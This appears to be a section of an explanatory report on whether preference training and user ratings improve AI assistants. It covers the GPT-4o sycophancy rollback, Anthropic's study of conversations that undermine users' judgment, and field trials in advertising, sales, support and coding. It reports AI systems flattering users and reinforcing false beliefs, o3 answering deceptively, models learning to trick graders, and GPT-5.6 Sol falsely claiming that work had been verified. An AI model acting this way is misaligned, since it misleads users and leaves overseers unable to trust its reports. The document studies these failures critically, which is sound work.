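The fullest account of what happened is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. Their reinforcement learning rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and pleasing to users. The weight given to each reward shapes how the model behaves.

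The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every chat, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

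In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless separately can together make an assistant more flattering. In a hypothetical example, suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point below an honest one on the main reward, and each of two changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 0.4 ahead, so testing them separately would find nothing wrong. Together, they put the flattering reply 0.2 ahead, and training then makes flattery more common.

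OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. It also doesn't explain how the clicks became a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and then over-optimised GPT-4o against it.

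A reward model trained on user clicks would learn from single answers instead of pairs. When a rater compares two answers to one prompt, the topic and the rater's mood affect both. A click rates one answer alone, so the reward model may score an answer highly partly because it resembles answers from cheerful chats.

### What each check could detect

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks before releasing it.

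| Check | What it covered | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Replies to fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no launch test tracked |
| Safety tests | Mostly requests from malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported | Harm from agreeing with an ordinary user |
| Hands-on testing | Impressions of experienced staff | Some felt the model was slightly "off" | Sycophancy, which testers had no explicit instruction to look for |
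| A/B test | Clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | Whether the replies they liked were good for them |

The A/B test was the weakest evidence of quality, because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had just added to training. The offline tests didn't depend on users' reactions, but they could only measure what their designers had thought to include.

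OpenAI released an update with good scores because trial users reacted positively, even though a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. It later called this the wrong decision. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and Lambert points out that odd models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them.

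He also asks whether the new version might have been a better assistant for most requests and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, a good average score in the A/B test could have been accurate and still hidden the problem.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and publish the known limitations of each update. These measures address how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and it didn't list ending training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among them.

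OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report, describes a change to the training itself. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, and used the scores as a reward signal to reduce it. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the model that replaced it. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69 per cent lower for free users and 75 per cent lower for paying users.

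OpenAI compared the model with the latest version of GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April update, so the improvement goes beyond undoing that mistake. But OpenAI also chose the definition of sycophancy, trained the model to score well on it and measured the result. If the scoring method misses a subtle kind of flattery, training may not discourage it and the test may not detect it.

### Ratings of conversations that may undermine users' judgment

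In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in another company's assistant. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

The researchers call a person "disempowered" when her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't truly her own, or her actions conflict with her values. They could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her, declare that her partner is "toxic", or write an entire break-up message for her.

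A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of potential. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

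Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. When Claude reinforced doubtful beliefs, it usually validated what the user already thought rather than inventing facts.

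The researchers also used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 per cent of them a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds.

Anthropic's research also found signs that harm had occurred in some conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had written, then came back to say that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". The thumbs-up rate in these cases was well below the baseline, partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify them. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, the thumbs-up rate was above the baseline.

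The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment likewise gave lower ratings once they knew how their purchases had turned out. Someone who sends a bad message may learn within hours that it was a mistake, but someone who believes in an imaginary conspiracy may never learn that it isn't real. Waiting before asking for a rating would therefore help more with regretted actions than with false beliefs.

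### What opt-in ratings can hide

Higher ratings don't prove that users prefer to have their judgment undermined. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also checked whether the subject of the conversation explained the difference in ratings and found consistent patterns across subjects.

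Because users choose whether to rate, thumbs-up rates can differ between kinds of conversation even when users are equally happy with them. Suppose half of all users are pleased with their conversation, and that 4 per cent of pleased users click thumbs up while 1 per cent of displeased users click thumbs down. The thumbs-up rate is then 80 per cent, close to the real baseline. If displeased users are only half as likely to leave a rating after a personal conversation, perhaps because rating shares the full text with Anthropic, the rate for those conversations rises to 89 per cent, although users are no happier with them than with any others.

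Timing may also affect the comparison. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over roughly the same period. The researchers compared these conversations with a single baseline for all 14 months. If such conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would raise their expected thumbs-up rate to about 80.7 per cent, nearly a point above the baseline. Timing could therefore explain a small gap between their rate and the baseline, but not a large one.

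The weaker conclusion is better supported. If users had disliked these conversations at the time, the thumbs-up rate should have been lower, but it wasn't. Developers therefore can't rely on thumbs ratings to detect the problem.

### What a preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues next asked whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would encourage the same behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used best-of-N sampling, selecting the reply that scored highest under a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

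The rate of disempowering replies changed little as N grew. Avoiding such replies whenever possible would have lowered the rate, so better options were available. By the covariance result, this suggests that the reward model's scores were largely unrelated to disempowerment. The scores didn't favor disempowering replies, as users seem to in the thumbs data, but selecting replies by those scores wouldn't have corrected the problem either.

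The labels are open to dispute, however. In one example, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old's tantrum over the television. Both replies recommend holding firm, but the one labelled disempowering gives direct instructions, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best. The reward model scored the direct reply 1.25 and the other 0.56. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they correspond to raters choosing the direct reply about two times in three. Many parents would reasonably make the same choice. The researchers found that their AI grader sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently because of such additions, and sometimes gave different labels for no apparent reason.

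### Users and paid raters

Paid raters and users make different mistakes because they have different reasons for rating. Paid raters follow written instructions, judge whatever the developer assigns, and usually have no personal stake in the answer. They may rush or misjudge what the user wanted. Users know what they wanted, but they have no instructions, rate only when they feel like it, and may be judging an answer about their own conduct.

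Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that whether the person rating an answer also wrote the prompt is important and understudied. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does both, especially when that person is a user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets offers some indirect support. Arena voters, who ask their own questions, favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims far more than Anthropic's crowd workers did. But the crowd workers also wrote their own messages, so writing the prompt can't explain the gap by itself. The Arena voters may have cared more about the answers, or the two groups may have seen different topics and models. A cleaner test would give paid raters and the users who asked the questions the same replies and the same instructions.

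The company's incentives also differ, because a user who dislikes an answer may leave for a competitor, while crowd workers are paid the same whichever answer they choose. Some people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, to keep users coming back. Lambert rejects this and calls the episode a training and evaluation error. He says people who train models' behaviour at several companies told him they weren't considering user retention.

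### What a thumbs-down can reveal

User feedback also helps developers find real faults. A programmer who runs an assistant's code and sees it crash has found a fault that a rater reading the code might miss. OpenAI says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is often useful and that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because it may mean only that the user noticed no fault.

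Developers can use complaints to build tests as well as rewards. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 at launch on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. Its individual claims were 33 per cent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18 per cent less likely to contain an error.

The second figure is smaller because a response counts as having an error if even one of its claims is false. If a response makes ten independent claims and the share of false ones falls by a third, from 15 to 10 per cent, the share of responses with at least one error falls by less than a fifth, from 80 to 65 per cent.

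OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the specific errors that users had reported.

Tests built from complaints tend to favour new models, because they consist of questions that an older model got wrong. If a model answers each question wrongly half the time, at random, and users flag only the failures, the same model would get half of the flagged questions right on a second attempt. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage could come from this effect if some of the complaints were about GPT-5.5. These tests also leave out every error that users believed.

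### Developers' measurements on production traffic

For a broader check, OpenAI used an AI model with web access to look for false claims in responses to prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use. The table gives the results from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The thinking models reason at length before answering, and o3 was the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking.

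| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were wrong | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The new models made roughly 15 per cent fewer claims per response, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. That explains only a small part of the improvement, because the share of claims that were wrong also fell. Human checkers agreed with the AI grader on 75 per cent of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

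These figures are better evidence of quality than thumbs ratings are, because they don't depend on whether users noticed the errors. But they don't show that preference training caused the improvement. OpenAI says it trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on their own knowledge, and it doesn't credit human preferences for the improvement.

OpenAI also warns that models can learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to "trick" fallible graders. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. When asked about an image that the testers had removed, o3 answered deceptively 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for gpt-5-thinking.

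Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast its behaviour by replaying real conversations. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow their data to be used this way, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. An AI judge then checked the new replies for misconduct. Compared with a replay using GPT-5.5 itself, concealed uncertainty fell by 10 per cent and false claims about completed work fell by about 30 per cent.

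OpenAI used a loose significance threshold (p < 0.1) and did not correct for the number of behaviours it compared, so the smaller change in particular could be chance. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. Because the method replays only the last reply, it can't show how a new model would influence a long conversation from the start. That matters for sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found that conversations reinforcing doubtful beliefs usually escalated.

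The results were worse in a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that users would strongly object to, although the rate remained low. In one case, it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't been. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible. OpenAI doesn't say which training method caused the changes in either kind of traffic.

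Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, but gives no figures in its summary. Such a decline is compatible with the rise in disempowerment potential among rated conversations. Over the same period, a growing share of those conversations were about personal subjects, and more of the users showed signs of vulnerability, so a less sycophantic model could still have had more conversations in which agreeing with the user did harm.

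## Field experiments that measure whether the task got done

Developers' measurements of real conversations compare whole models, so they can't show what preference training contributed. A developer could measure that contribution with a field experiment that gives half its users an SFT model and the other half the same model after preference training, then compares how much each group gets done. No published trial appears to have done this with a model trained on raters' judgments. The closest trial used clicks on advertisements in place of ratings.

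Most field trials instead compare a finished assistant with no assistant or with a rival product, so they measure the combined effect of everything that went into the assistant. For example, a support worker might close 10 cases a day alone, 13 with an SFT assistant, and 12 with that assistant after preference training. A trial comparing the finished assistant with no assistant would show a 20 per cent gain, even though preference training had made the assistant less useful.

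### Advertising text trained on clicks

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested two models for a Meta tool that rewrites an advertiser's text in several versions. Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and learned to imitate rewrites by contractors and by a larger language model. One, AdLlama, then went through reinforcement learning.

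The preference data came from old advertisements. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and audience, so the researchers could pair these texts and treat the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, then applied PPO with a KL penalty and a length penalty. AdLlama's training differed from ordinary RLHF mainly because the preferences came from people who saw the ads rather than from raters.

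In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned each of 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two models. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 per cent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per 100 views (p = 0.03). The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their text, 19.9 on average against 16.8, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more versions to choose from rather than from better text.

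Meta had already trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF, so the control model was not a pure SFT model either. The trial measures what training on clicks added to a model already trained on raters' preferences.

Clicks measure an advertisement's appeal, which is part of its purpose, but the advertiser ultimately wants sales. The researchers used clicks as a proxy because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. If the share of clicks that led to a purchase fell by more than about 6 per cent, the 6.7 per cent rise in clicks would bring no extra sales. A text that exaggerates a discount could have that effect. The trial is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change how real people respond, but it didn't measure whether the new texts were more accurate or led to better purchases.

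### A sales agent trained on what came before a sale

A much larger trial, published in October 2026, tested an AI sales agent called Javo. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) says his company trained it from the open model Qwen3-32B. The company first used SFT to teach it to write the seller's side of real commercial conversations, then applied preference training with 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in conversations. In each pair, the preferred message came before progress, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the rejected one came before the customer stalled or left. The company used a further set of examples to teach the agent not to invent discounts or product claims.

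Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, or an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools as Javo. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the site's own staff instead.

| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% (5.1 to 14.9) |
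| GPT-5.2 agent | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +21.6% (16.9 to 26.3) |
| Human staff | Same | +0.5% (−5.0 to 6.0) |

These experiments measure outcomes rather than ratings, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. Javo and GPT-5.2 differ in their base models and in every later stage of training.

The results also need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum, the sole author, founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and he does not report registering the study or having its statistics independently reviewed. Javo earned 10.0 per cent more per visitor than no agent but 16.9 per cent more than the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6 per cent less than no agent. That would be a surprisingly large effect, since only 8 per cent of visitors wrote to either agent, but the intervals are wide enough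 that the true difference could be close to zero.

The paper tests the training stages separately only in two offline tests. One scored conversations with simulated buyers on a scale from 0 to 10. The other measured how often the agent completed retail tasks while following the shop's policies.

| Version | Score with simulated buyers | Retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.73 | 65% |
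| After SFT only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without the examples on discounts and claims | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

The second and third rows show that preference training made the agent better at selling to simulated buyers but considerably worse at following shop policy. Adding the examples on discounts and claims reversed that decline while lowering the sales score only slightly. Those examples may also help explain why auditors found unsupported claims in only 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages in the field, against 0.56 per cent for GPT-5.2. No real visitor talked to a version trained without those examples, or to one trained only with SFT.

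### The same feedback used three ways in customer support

In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) report both offline comparisons and live trials, and the two support different conclusions. At their company, T-Tech, a 7-billion-parameter model suggests a support operator's next step, such as sending a message or opening a form, and the operator accepts the suggestion or does something else.

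Each correction produces a preference pair in which the operator's action is preferred to the model's. When the researchers trained the SFT model on these pairs, its accuracy at predicting operators' actions in past sessions fell from 76.0 to 70.0 per cent with DPO, and to 68.7 per cent with a related method, anchored preference optimisation (APO).

The researchers suggest several causes. The pairs came only from cases where an operator had stepped in, which are harder than usual. Some kinds of correction were so common that the model could satisfy the training objective by shifting towards a frequent action regardless of the situation. And many of the rejected suggestions were acceptable, an estimated 37.2 per cent in a review based on 9,370 rejections. In those cases, the operator might have wanted a softer phrase or an optional extra check.

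The accuracy score has a similar weakness. It counts a suggestion as wrong if it differs from what the operator did, even when both would have worked, so some of the lost accuracy may be harmless.

The same feedback was more useful in other forms. Adding 40,000 corrections to the SFT data as examples to imitate raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9 to 25.7 per cent, but barely changed accuracy on ordinary cases. The researchers also trained a second model, a critic, to predict whether an operator would accept a suggestion. The critic's approvals were right 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for approvals based on the first model's own confidence. In the live system, the critic decides which important actions go ahead without a person.

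The live trials measured how much time operators spent per customer.

| Change tested | Customers per group | Operator time per customer | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From operators alone to the automated system | 15,500 | 227 → 139 seconds | −39% (−42 to −35) |
| From a scripted chatbot to the automated system | 77,000 | 125 → 105 seconds | −16% (−20 to −12) |
| Removing an operator's final approval | 17,000 | 188 → 150 seconds | −25% (−28 to −23) |

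The averages in the last row show a fall of 20 per cent, not the reported 25 per cent. Reviewers who did not know which system had handled each case found no significant change in how correctly cases were resolved. That makes the time savings more convincing, because a system could also save time by closing cases badly.

None of these trials compared the SFT model with the DPO or APO version. The 39 per cent saving is evidence for the whole system, including the critic and the rules for handing a case back to an operator. It can't offset the offline loss from preference tuning, because the live system did not use the preference-tuned models.

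The time measure also has a gap, because the system counts a session as fully automated if the customer stops replying and a time limit passes. A customer who gives up is therefore counted the same way as one whose problem was solved. The reviewers may have caught some of these cases, but the 45 per cent of sessions reported as automated could include others.

### Trials of whole assistants

Other field studies, several of which Tannenbaum summarises, give some people an assistant and withhold it from others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI assistance made customer-support workers more productive, with the largest gains among novices. On an international shopping platform, Fang and colleagues found that a chatbot answering questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3 per cent compared with no service. Return rates and customers' ratings did not get worse.

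These results are good evidence that assistants can be useful at work. But novices may have benefited from knowledge the model gained in its original training, or from SFT on good examples. The preference stage could have helped, done nothing or done some harm.

Outcomes can also change even if the assistant's answers stay the same. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers when customers did not know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers beforehand cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. The disclosure did not make the chatbot less capable, so purchases measure customers' trust as well as the quality of the conversation.

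Some trials measure how much people use the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots that Meta built for conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained them with supervised fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning, and compared new releases with a baseline in seven-day trials. Seven of eight new models increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in engagement breadth and 19.4 per cent in engagement depth.

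Engagement is a reasonable measure for a chatbot meant to entertain, but it is closer to approval than to task success. Someone who writes more messages may be enjoying the conversation or still waiting for a useful answer. The models' rate of following instructions also rose, from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, so at least one kind of quality improved along with engagement. Each release combined several changes, so the trials can't show which of them produced either gain.

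### Whether programmers worked faster with the assistant they preferred

A more controlled experiment recorded both what people liked and how well they did. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. Some participants had no AI help. Others used one of several models, through either a chat assistant or an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed.

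The table compares the three models that the researchers tested in both forms. Participants without AI help averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat messages from which users copied code | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds faster |
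| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | 78 seconds faster |

GPT-3.5 came first on every measure. CodeLlama 34B got the lowest approval scores but saved users far more time than CodeLlama 7B. Among chat users, those with the 34B model finished tasks 22.8 per cent faster than those with the 7B model (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 38.7). A developer choosing between the two by acceptance rates or helpfulness ratings would have picked the 7B model.

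The evidence that people actively preferred the smaller model is weaker. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with no AI (p = 0.04, against 0.12 for CodeLlama 34B), and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. Approval did not reflect the larger model's advantage in this study, but the study tested too few models to show that approval and performance are unrelated in general.

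Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama 34B. More than half of those who commented on its autocomplete said the suggestions ignored the context, and some chat users complained about the wait. Its replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other two models' replies, but the delay didn't measurably slow people's work.

Programmers often accept code just to look at it properly and then delete it, so whether they kept a suggestion was a better guide to its usefulness than whether they accepted it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 stayed in place more often than those from CodeLlama 7B, which matches the results for speed.

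People also rated chat assistants as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, though they performed about equally well with either. For CodeLlama, chat used a version tuned to act as an assistant while autocomplete used the base model, so either the tuning or the change of interface could equally well have raised ratings without raising productivity. An experiment on preference training would have to keep the interface the same and change only the model.

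Whether AI assistance saved time also depended on the task. It cut the average time for data-handling tasks by 26.3 per cent and for editing existing code by 17.1 per cent, but increased it by 11.4 per cent for algorithmic problems. An overall average can therefore hide tasks that take longer with the assistant.

### Harm that appears after the trial

Outcome measures miss effects that appear after the researchers stop measuring. In the programming experiment, code that passed its tests counted as a success even if an attacker could later exploit it. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure security or whether relying on an assistant erodes programmers' skills, and neither problem would be likely to show up within the experiment's 35 minutes.

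The sales trial deducted refunds and cancellations made up to 30 days after it ended, which should account for purchases that customers quickly regretted. It didn't measure whether customers came back or what they thought of the product a year later. Its main outcome was the seller's revenue, so a sale would count as a success even if the customer paid for features she didn't need, as long as she kept the product. Liang and colleagues instead scored their simulated purchases by what the buyer gained.

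Personal advice is even harder to follow up, because its consequences may take years to appear and nobody can observe what would have happened with different advice. Researchers could address the second problem by randomly assigning people to the SFT model or the preference-trained one and comparing the two groups' average outcomes, without having to judge any individual's decision.

Serious harms are also rare, and most trials are too small to detect a change in them. In Anthropic's study of Claude, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to give the user false beliefs. If preference training doubled that rate, a trial would need roughly 31,000 conversations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance threshold. Among the trials of support and programming help described here, only the customer-support trial against a scripted chatbot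 had groups clearly larger than that, and it measured operators' time.

Large developers have enough users for such a trial. They could keep a small, consenting group on the SFT version for several months, then ask that group and other users about the decisions they made. They would also need evidence beyond what users report, since someone who still believes a false answer can't report it as a mistake.
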